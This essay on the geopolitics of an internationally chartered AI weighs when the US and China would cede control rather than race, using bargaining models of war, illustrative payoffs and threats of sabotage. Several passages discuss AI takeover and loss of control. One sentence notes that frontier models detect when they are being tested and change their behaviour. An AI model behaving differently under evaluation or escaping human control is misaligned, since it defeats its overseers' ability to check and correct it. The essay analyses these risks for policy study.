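# Why leading AI powers would or would not cede control to an internationally chartered AI

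## What a leading power would be giving up

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Some proposals for its arrival call for a treaty creating one AI system with authority over matters of global importance, such as preventing war or stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival system. The United States currently leads in AI, with China some months behind. These two states would have to give up the most, and each might prefer to win the race to superintelligence alone. What either would lose depends on the treaty's terms and on how powerful the AI turns out to be.

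Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage before superintelligence. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than the people who do them. *Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The term does not specify whose goals those are, so an AI that faithfully serves a dictator counts as aligned. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other actors.

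A *chartered AI* is an AI system that states create under an international agreement. This agreement, the charter, sets the system's powers, its goals and who may change them. A charter might empower the AI to shut down any unlicensed attempt to build a competitor, forbid it to interfere with national tax law, and require the consent of nine-tenths of the members to change either clause. The charter offers protection only if the AI is aligned, meaning that its builders can make it follow the charter.

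### Degrees of ceding control

A state that cedes control gives up its ability to decide alone what the most capable AI does, and it cannot easily regain that ability. A government could accept some of the steps below and refuse the rest.

| Step | What the leading power gives up | Can it take the step back? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Some secrecy and speed: it hears other states before it acts | Yes, at any time |
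| Weighted vote | Sole decision: other members vote too, though the leader can still block | Yes, while it keeps its own chips, staff and models |
| Loss of the veto | The power to block: a majority can overrule it | Yes, by leaving, at the price of whatever it has pooled |
| Loss of the right to withdraw | The exit | Only by breaking the treaty, and only if it can still build a comparable AI |
| An AI that acts on its charter without further human approval | A say over individual decisions | Only if the charter allows amendment and the AI complies, or if someone can physically stop it |

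MacAskill's own plan is near the top of this table. The *Forethought series* on an international AGI project calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international project that developed the first global satellite communications network. Other countries would have a limited say, and the United States would run the project day to day.

A state with a strong army and a working AI industry can leave nearly any treaty, whatever the text says, but once it has closed its own laboratories, it can no longer leave in practice, even if the treaty allows it. Withdrawal can also become harder without any vote to restrict it, because a member that stops training its own models falls further behind the shared one every month. Governments consider this in advance. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that major powers prefer agreements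 whose sudden collapse would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage.

The same paper describes two possible ways to keep even a far-reaching step reversible. Engineers might design training runs to require a cryptographic key from each major power. Or the members could put the data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike. Both methods would let a state stop the AI but not steer it. A key to training runs would not stop a system that has already been trained, and the threat of a strike works only while the AI cannot defend the site.

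### Other arrangements that resemble a chartered AI

Leading powers would give up far less under a non-proliferation treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the AI version "NPT+", after the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). A few states would keep the technology and agree on norms for its use, and the states that go without it would receive economic benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the most feasible of the multilateral options because it protects the position of the states already ahead.

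Verified limits on AI training would also bind the leading powers. States might cap the computing power used to train any model and check one another's compliance, or let an international body block large training runs. Below the cap, states and firms would still build and command their own AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also expect it would be hard to compensate a country for giving up a significant lead.

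A chartered AI would probably need an international monopoly, in which a single international body holds the most capable AI, because the owner of an equally strong system could ignore the charter. This arrangement differs from most plans for an international project in who commands the AI. MacAskill envisions a project that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and the simplest way to run one is to have the AI obey a board of those governments. A chartered AI instead follows the charter, and the member states have only the powers over it that the charter grants them.

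On the board of an international body, a leading power can bargain over every decision, trade votes, stall or threaten to leave. With a chartered AI, it bargains mainly once, before the system starts, over a charter that must cover situations nobody has yet imagined. Signing such a charter is frightening, but relying on a board is also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state or group of states could capture the international body and exclude the others from its benefits. A faction that captured the board of a chartered AI would gain less, provided it could not rewrite the charter. If a simple majority of the board could amend the charter at will, the board would effectively control the AI.

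### The first AGI project as a world government

The importance of these distinctions depends on how much power the AI would bring. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone intending it.

If alignment is achievable, whoever builds the first AGI must decide what to align it to. The most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including when the AI's written constitution is unclear or someone wants to change it. By default, then, the project controls the AGI and any systems the AGI builds.

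The argument then depends on an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress accelerates as a result. If the explosion is large enough, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless others check it in time. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop competitors from developing superintelligence. The project could still choose to hand power back, for instance by publishing the model or giving it to political leaders, but nobody else could compel it to.

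This outcome is more likely if the intelligence explosion is fast, so that rivals have little time to react; sustained, so that the resulting system is far more capable than anything else in the world; and concentrated, so that the project can carry it through without relying on outsiders who might cut off supplies. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that nobody knows how far any of these conditions will hold, and they describe their examples as speculative and their note as work in progress. They think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but claim only that the evidence cannot rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. This supports caution more than it supports a forecast, because a government that signs away control cannot dismiss even a modest chance of permanent subordination.

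The risk that an AI's builder ends up governing the world also depends on who the builder is. A private company is the least likely to do so, since its own government can watch it and seize it. A single state faces threats from other states, which could go to war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking until they get access to the model. A consortium of governments is harder to restrain because it would have more military power, might contain the whole semiconductor supply chain, and would have fewer potential adversaries outside it. This complicates the case for a chartered AI, because the kind of coalition that could create one is also the kind that outsiders could least restrain. MacAskill and Hadshar still favour a multilateral project, because several governments with real control can resist if one of them turns authoritarian.

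If the argument is right, a charter is much closer to a constitution than to an arms control treaty. Under an ordinary treaty, each state keeps its own forces and courts, and states comply partly because the others can retaliate if they cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that this kind of reciprocity requires states to deal with each other repeatedly, and that with transformative AI a single breach might make later retaliation impossible. Once an AI can disarm any state, a member keeps its laws, territory and army only to the extent that the charter protects them and the AI follows the charter. The clauses on the use of force and on amendment would then determine how much sovereignty the United States or China kept.

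States outside the agreement face the same prospect without having consented to it. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that this would make those states more willing to steal model weights (the files that make up a trained AI), take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes, so they recommend credible reassurances that the project will respect outsiders' sovereignty. For members, they recommend an explicitly interim arrangement with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years, as Intelsat had. A time limit makes the step formally reversible, but it helps a leading power only if the renegotiation happens while the AI, or whoever controls it, still needs that power's agreement.

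Refusing also puts a state's sovereignty at risk, because the state may later be subject to a rival's AI that has no charter. Whether this danger creates a bargaining range, a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, depends on each side's chances of winning the AI race.

If the conditions fail, though, the charter would resemble the founding treaty of an unusually important international agency. If progress is slow, competitors catch up before a lead turns into dominance. If it levels off, Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ could be enough for stability, since states that already have good and safe AI would gain little from risking more. If AI development depends on many suppliers, the countries that make the chips keep their leverage. By joining, a leading power would give up money, secrets and some commercial advantage, and it could leave if it came to regret the bargain. It would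 also gain less from joining, because no rival could dominate it either.

### Who leads in late 2026

American companies are ahead, and recent estimates of their lead over China range from about three to eight months. The newest comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On 3 December the gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so the estimate depends a good deal on how recently each side has released a model.

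The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured wider gaps earlier in the year. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. These results fit the longer record. On the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry names Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking and other cyber skills.

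Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap with the US by performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, which is hard to convert into months. All these comparisons cover only released models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so neither government can tell its rival's true position from a public ranking. A lead of three to eight months would mean little if progress were slow but might be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion.

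The leading models belong to firms. Industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Fudan University's commentary on Stanford's AI Index. The companies near the front, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. Washington would therefore have to take control of the strongest American systems before it could cede that control. It may have the legal means. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and lets the president direct the supply of essential materials and facilities. Together these powers might allow the government to bring AGI development into one project of its own.

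MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to intervene in any private project that reaches AGI first, probably in haste and without involving other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues think private ownership makes some agreements easier until then, because outside monitoring of companies faces lower political obstacles than outside monitoring of states. But they doubt that governments will stay uninvolved for long.

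## When a shared AI would beat racing

A leading power has reason to join a chartered AI only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside it. A state's *walk-away value* is what it expects to get with no agreement. For the United States and China, walking away probably means continuing to race. If so, each state's walk-away value depends on each side's chance of winning, what winning and losing would be worth, and the damage that racing does. Political scientists first developed the tools for this comparison to explain wars.

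### Why a costly conflict leaves room for a deal

Governments know before a war starts that it will be expensive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they do not avoid the expense by agreeing beforehand to terms that reflect the likely result. In his example, two parties bargain over $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking everything, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

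In the general version, the whole prize is worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p, and fighting makes the two states lose c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> respectively. A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from fighting and will accept any larger share. B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so it will let A have anything up to p + c<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, and its width is the two states' combined losses from war. The probability of victory determines only where the range lies.

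Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes, which matters a great deal for superintelligence. The more a state hopes to win, the less a fixed expense such as a data centre counts, and the narrower the bargaining range. Only costs that grow with the prize, such as a risk of destroying it, can keep the range wide.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) looks at the same bargain from the side of the state that has to give way. State A wants more territory from state B, and a war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. If A's chance of winning is p, it expects p(1 − d) from fighting, so B can avoid war by conceding that much. Conceding leaves B with 1 − p(1 − d), while fighting gives it an expected (1 − p)(1 − d). The difference is d, the value the war would have destroyed, so B should prefer to concede however large the demand. Yet in 1939 Britain became surer of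 what Hitler wanted and chose to fight. Powell concludes that ignorance alone cannot explain such wars, and that the deeper problem is often a shift in power that makes promises hard to believe.

Fearon's result also requires that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over. Control of a single AI looks indivisible, like the Spanish throne that France and Prussia went to war over in 1870. But Fearon points out that states can usually create intermediate settlements by paying each other, taking turns or linking one issue to another. A charter could likewise divide votes, vetoes, income and protected areas of national law.

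War always destroys something that a settlement would have saved, but a charter might be slower, worse run or technically more dangerous than the AI race it replaces. A bargaining range, meaning a set of terms that every power prefers to racing, is therefore not guaranteed to exist.

### An illustrative race

The following numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything. Suppose the leader wins the race with probability 0.6 and the rival with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Winning is worth 90, losing 10 and catastrophe 0. The walk-away values are:

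- Leader: 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 56
- Rival: 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 24

Together the two states expect 80 out of a possible 100. The missing 20 is the average loss to catastrophe.

Suppose a charter offers 100 to divide but carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is 95. The leader needs at least 56/95, or about 59%, and the rival needs about 25%. Any split that gives the leader between 59% and 75% leaves both better off than racing. These are shares of everything the AI makes possible, including safety and influence, so a state with 59% of the value need not have 59% of the votes.

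If the charter carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, its expected value falls to 75. The leader then needs about 75% of that value and the rival 32%, so no split can satisfy both. The break-even point is a 20% risk, the same as in the race. The danger of catastrophe therefore favours a charter only if the charter lowers that danger.

Assigning the catastrophe a lower value does not change the break-even point. At −100 instead of 0, the range under the safer charter widens to between 43% and 91%, but under the riskier charter the two states' demands add up to 120%. An official who becomes convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone therefore still needs a reason to think that the shared project would be safer. One such reason is that its engineers could delay a dangerous step without fearing that a competitor would overtake them. That reason no longer holds if members keep secret projects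 of their own or if outsiders are close behind.

Other harms from racing can make a less safe charter acceptable to both sides. If war damage and sabotage would take a further 5 from each side, the walk-away values drop to 51 and 19. Both sides would then accept even the charter with a 25% risk, provided the stronger side's share is between 68% and about 75%.

A government's attitude to risk also matters. The calculations so far treat a certain 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing as equally good, but a cautious government would prefer the certain 50. A common way to represent caution is to value each outcome at its square root, so that going from 0 to 25 counts as much as going from 25 to 100. On that basis, the leader would accept about 44% under a charter with a 5% risk, instead of 59%. If the rival is equally cautious, both would accept a charter slightly more dangerous than the race,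 up to a risk of about 26%, because it spares them the gamble between winning and losing. Fearon thinks most leaders dislike such gambles, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

Fear of a rival can also make a leader more willing to accept a shared AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind, an attitude they compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Such an official would rather race than pause alone, but racing can also end in defeat. If losing is worth −50, the leader's walk-away value falls from 56 to 44, and it should settle for about 46% under the safer charter, provided it trusts the charter to protect it.

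Some states may care mainly about their position relative to others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A state that pauses alone to work on safety then loses security, so both race and do as little alignment work as they can. If the two states in the example cared only about the gap between them, the leader would demand at least 67% and the rival would concede at most 67%, so neither could gain from a deal. But states that cared only about the gap would also treat the ruin of both countries as a tie, which few governments would accept. If each state weighs the other's gains half as heavily as its own, there is again a narrow range of deals both would accept, from 64% to 69%.

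### When both sides expect to win

The example assumes that both governments agree on the odds. If each party in Fearon's $100 dispute is certain of victory, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. The same can happen in an AI race with much milder optimism. Suppose the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and the rival's at 0.1, while the rival puts both chances at 0.4. The leader then expects 64 and the rival expects 40. These add up to 104, so even a risk-free charter would fail.

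Such disagreements are likely with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments can count planes and missiles but cannot easily count AI, and that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. President Trump said in September 2026, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so".

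Karl Mueller suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they learn and put the technology to better use. Both governments could therefore be optimistic, Washington because it builds the best models and Beijing because it expects to deploy them faster.

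Fearon argues that rational governments should learn something from their disagreement alone, since there can be only one true probability. They could also compare evidence, but a state has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so its rival has reason to discount its claims. Proof can also be risky, because a laboratory that demonstrates a secret model may reveal how to copy it or prompt the other side to attack.

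Overconfidence about who is winning the race is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than uncertainty. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, conjecture that states would find a pause more attractive if they were less sure who was ahead. A government that admits it might be losing expects less from refusing a deal.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most direct argument that leading powers overvalue racing. It accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. It then argues that these assumptions make the race too dangerous to enter.

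The advantage would be decisive only if the AI's military capability grew very suddenly and it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong motive to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then the leader would have no competitor to fear. The leader might keep its project secret, but its power consumption, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare any time for safety.

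The risk of losing control grows for similar reasons. An AI that can defeat every army could also defeat the state that made it. A sudden jump in capability would leave engineers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI would give a state a decisive advantage, humans are more likely to lose control of it and the harm would be greater if they did, but they do not estimate how likely that is.

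Even a fully controlled AI would threaten the winner's own political system, because the few people commanding it would have the same advantage over the legislature, the courts and the army that their country had over its rivals. The usual limits on executive power would become advisory, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an adaptation of the original paper. This argument carries less weight in Beijing because China's leaders have no liberal democracy to protect, though they might still fear that whoever ran the project could overthrow them.

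Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even quite poor verification would be enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

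Supporters of racing see a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent this view, which they reject, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The main question is whether a state that races alone and takes the whole prize does better than it would under mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it does much worse, because it still faces attack, loss of control and upheaval at home.

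Roussel and colleagues offer a way to check which view is right. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The result depends on how bad that loss would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

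- If the loss is less than about 1.6 times as large as the benefit, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as large, they face a trust dilemma.
- If it is larger still, each pauses regardless of what the other does.

A lopsided race can produce a different problem, in which the leader would pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. Whether the race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on what each government believes about catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear it. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic AI risks, and the AI safety institutes founded since. This is weak evidence, because a government can sign a declaration or fund a testing institute without giving up anything important.

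Even a shared belief that the race is ruinous may not stop it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect it to leave them worse off, because letting the other side build superintelligence first would be worse. Voluntary pauses do not help in this region, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar case, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would change that decision if it lowered the estimated chance of Chinese success below 10%.

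The Manhattan Trap argues for restraint, though, whereas a chartered AI would have to be built, with some remaining risk that people would lose control of it or that a faction would capture it. A charter is therefore worth signing only if it is better than a verified halt as well as a race. The case for a charter is stronger if a halt would be hard to sustain. Katzke and Futerman concede that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to build superintelligence with much less computing power.

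### Leaders who would still race

A government can escape the trap by rejecting one of its premises. The table reworks the illustrative example for a leader that thinks alignment is easy, one that thinks its lead is safe, and one that expects only a modest advantage. In each case the rival shares the leader's belief.

| Belief | Leader wins / rival wins / catastrophe | Walk-away values (leader, rival) | Charter's risk | Leader's share that both accept |
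|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% / 20% / 20% | 56, 24 | 5% | 59–75% |
| Alignment is easy | 73% / 25% / 2% | 68, 30 | 1% | 69–70% |
| The lead is safe | 85% / 5% / 10% | 77, 13 | 5% | 81–86% |
| The advantage is modest (winning is worth 60, losing 40) | 60% / 20% / 20% | 44, 36 | 5% | 46–62% |

If alignment is easy, a charter offers almost no benefit except avoiding war and sabotage. Some supporters of racing argue that it even helps alignment, because researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously but think a race would undermine safety research overall.

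To be confident that an AI is aligned, leaders would also need better evidence than developers can now provide. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, so a good test score may not predict how they behave in use. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The forecast doesn't address whether developers could contain such a system, but it suggests that a leader who considers alignment easy is relying on a disputed opinion.

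A leader with a safe lead can slow down for safety without being overtaken, so the table gives it a lower risk of catastrophe. It can also demand more than four-fifths of the value. A lead of three to eight months hardly justifies confidence that it is safe, particularly if spies can steal the model. But a government bargains on the odds it perceives, so even mistaken confidence can prevent a deal. If Katzke and Futerman are right about what a losing state would do, a truly safe lead would also give the rival more reason to attack, which could leave the leader less certain of benefiting from winning the technical race.

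Fearon himself defends the belief that AI brings only a modest advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence. To succeed in a first strike, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and could not test the plan beforehand. A country facing a near-perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs across the border instead. North Korea has less than a tenth of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. By the same reasoning, China could lose the AI race and still be safe from conquest.

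In the table, a modest advantage mainly shifts the bargain towards equality. The range is as wide as in the original example because the risk of catastrophe is the same. In practice that risk might also be lower, because an AI that cannot defeat a nuclear power may be less able to destroy its makers. The case for a charter would then weaken along with the case for racing.

Fearon's argument concerns only what one state could do to another, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. He also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Mueller adds that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI, so a false fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could still start a war.

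### The threat of sabotage

A rival can make racing unattractive without starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading powers already live under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominance, others would disable its project. They might begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb data centres. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still not protect it from hackers or disloyal employees.

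The effect on a charter depends on how reliable the threat is. An unreliable threat lowers a leader's walk-away value, since the leader may spend heavily on a project that someone then wrecks. A fully reliable threat could make a charter unnecessary, because each state would hold back for fear of attack while keeping its existing AI and its independence. If such a stand-off were worth 60 to the leader and 35 to the rival in the illustrative example, the charter with a 5% risk would add no value.

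Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this stand-off. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective without verification, and think that a secretive American project would provoke China, which could watch the site by satellite and strike it. They also mention an international consortium, which they compare to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but they note that the consortium idea has attracted less interest from policymakers. Including China in a consortium would make the most likely saboteur a part-owner, though excluded states would still have a reason to attack.

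Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage is strong enough to stop a race. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to risk a war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work.

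A threat to risk nuclear war over a rival's AI could become more credible if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again to prevent a rival's permanent dominance. The threat would be most credible very late in the race, when governments would have the least time to negotiate an alternative.

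Smaller attacks could come much earlier. Mueller observes that some methods of attacking AI projects take few resources, so a state might try them even with little chance of success, and that the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. A state cannot easily threaten to retaliate against an unknown attacker. A leader should therefore expect some sabotage throughout the race, even if no single attack would stop it.

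## Why promises about future power are hard to believe

Two states can both prefer a deal to a race and still fail to reach a deal. The deal may require one of them to share power or wealth later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. If the other state foresees this, it has little reason to accept a promise to share. Powell regards this *commitment problem* as one of only two broad explanations for why rational states fight. The other is that they lack information about each other.

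Powell argues that a deal can benefit both sides even when they cannot divide the prize. Suppose only one state can control the AI, and the leading state would win a fight over it 60% of the time. Both states would do better on average by drawing lots with the same odds, because they would avoid the damage of a fight. But the state that lost the draw would still have its army and laboratories, and could fight anyway. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit for both parties but useless if the loser can go to court afterwards.

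### How a shift in power destroys a deal

In this example with invented numbers, a leader and a rival have one unit of value to divide now and another later. The rival can try to stop the leader's AI project today, by sabotage or force, and would succeed with probability 0.7. The winner of a conflict takes everything in both periods, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the rival and 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the leader. Peace preserves the full 2 units, so any deal that gives the rival between 1.3 and 1.5 leaves both better off.

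The leader can give at most the whole of the first unit today, so the rival has to trust it for at least 0.3 of the second. What that trust is worth depends on how far the rival's chance of winning falls in the meantime:

- If it falls to 0.05, the leader could secure 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 of the second unit by fighting, and will not settle for less. The rival can expect at most 0.15 later and 1.15 in total, so it attacks now.
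- If it falls only to 0.3, the leader could secure 0.6 by fighting. The rival can then expect up to 0.4 later and 1.4 in total, which is better than attacking.

If the later chance is below the break-even point of 0.2, the two states fight, although both know all the numbers and would have preferred a deal. The leader may be sincere when it offers 0.4 of the second unit, but the rival has to consider what the leader will want once it is stronger.

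Even in the second case, peace is not assured. If the leader can dictate terms in the second period, it will offer the rival only what it would get by fighting, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rival's total of 1.2 is again too low to prevent an attack.

Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts between periods by more than the surplus from peace, which is the total value to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. For patient states in a long relationship, if conflict destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, a state will attack when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points if conflict would destroy a fifth of the value. If it would destroy half, the threshold is 100 points, so no fall is large enough to cause an attack.

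This formula complicates Hendrycks and colleagues' case for deterring an AI project by sabotage. A cyberattack that destroyed only 5% of the value at stake would be worth launching to prevent a fall of little more than five points. Sabotage that destroys so little makes the threat against a runaway project more believable, but it also gives rivals a reason to attack over much smaller advances.

An advantage to striking first can have the same effect without any progress in AI. A state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which Powell shows is itself a shift in power. If American and Chinese hackers could each cripple the other side's data centres by moving first, both governments would risk such an attack for as long as they kept talking.

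Powell also describes a domestic version of this problem, in which a government may prefer conflict to a settlement that is good for the country if winning would help it stay in office and settling would not. Its domestic opponents could promise to treat it well after a settlement, but nothing would hold them to that promise once they were in power. The leaders of a national AI project might similarly resist a charter because they expect to lose influence at home.

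Finally, a state may attack because deterrence is expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A long stand-off over AI would also be costly, since each side would have to guard its own data centres, watch the other side's and keep pace with the other side's research. These costs would make a charter that ended them more valuable to both sides, but they would also make a successful attack more valuable.

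### Handing over control in stages

States might avoid sudden shifts in power by making many small concessions. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies two states that bargain over territory repeatedly. The territory a state holds in one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next, so each concession weakens the state that makes it. One might expect that state to fight at once rather than make the first concession.

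Fearon proves that the states never fight if neither enjoys gambling, they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and a small gain in territory brings only a small gain in military strength. The state making demands then asks for just little enough that the other would rather give way than go to war.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of victory equals its share of the territory. Suppose each state values next year 10% less than this year, and a war would harm the weaker side as much as losing a year's use of all the territory. The stronger side can then take 1% of the territory each year, and a state that began with half would disappear after 50 years. If the territory had no effect on military strength, the stronger side could take 10% immediately but would then stop. States therefore give up sources of power more slowly than other things, but they may keep giving them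 up until they have none left.

The weaker state's survival depends mainly on how much a small advantage changes the odds of victory when the two sides are nearly equal. If it changes them a great deal, the stronger state gradually absorbs the weaker one, but if the effect is slight, the two usually settle near equality. In an intelligence explosion, a small advantage would probably matter a great deal, because a small lead in AI would speed up the research that extends it. Even a peaceful series of concessions could then leave one power at the other's mercy.

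The third condition fails where a small concession makes the side receiving it much stronger. Fearon mentions rivers, mountain ranges and strategic land such as the Golan Heights. An army that crosses a river may then be able to take the capital, so the defender may fight for the far bank even though the land is worth little. The attacker would like to promise to stop there, but the defender could not trust it to.

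A leading power could move most of the way to a chartered AI in small steps. It could open its data centres to inspectors one at a time, transfer chips to the shared project in batches and gradually give other members' votes more weight. But the last step, in which the leader closes its own frontier laboratories or the members start an AI that nobody can stop, would suddenly remove most of the leader's ability to go back. Making the earlier steps smaller would not reduce that loss.

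Suppose the leader's chance of breaking away and winning would be 0.6 before the last step and 0.05 after it. If breaking away would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, Powell's limit is a fall of 25 points, and the leader's chance would fall by 55. The members could let the leader keep enough chips and staff to hold its chance above 0.35, but then the step would no longer be irrevocable. Or they could arrange for a breakaway to destroy more than about 35% of the value, but building that into a treaty would be dangerous.

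Powell's limit of d/(1 − d) also depends on who sets the terms, as he shows in an appendix. It applies in the case more favourable to peace, when the state giving way can dictate them. That state then keeps most of the surplus from peace, so it has more to lose by fighting. If the state making demands can dictate the terms, a jump of any size may be enough to lead to war.

In Fearon's model, however, a jump causes war only if one state would rather fight than live with the present division forever. If both can tolerate that division, they may keep it. A staged handover might likewise stop one step before the end, with joint inspections and shared chips but no AI that could overrule the leader. That would be a considerable achievement, but the leader could still race.

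### Bargaining over the shift itself

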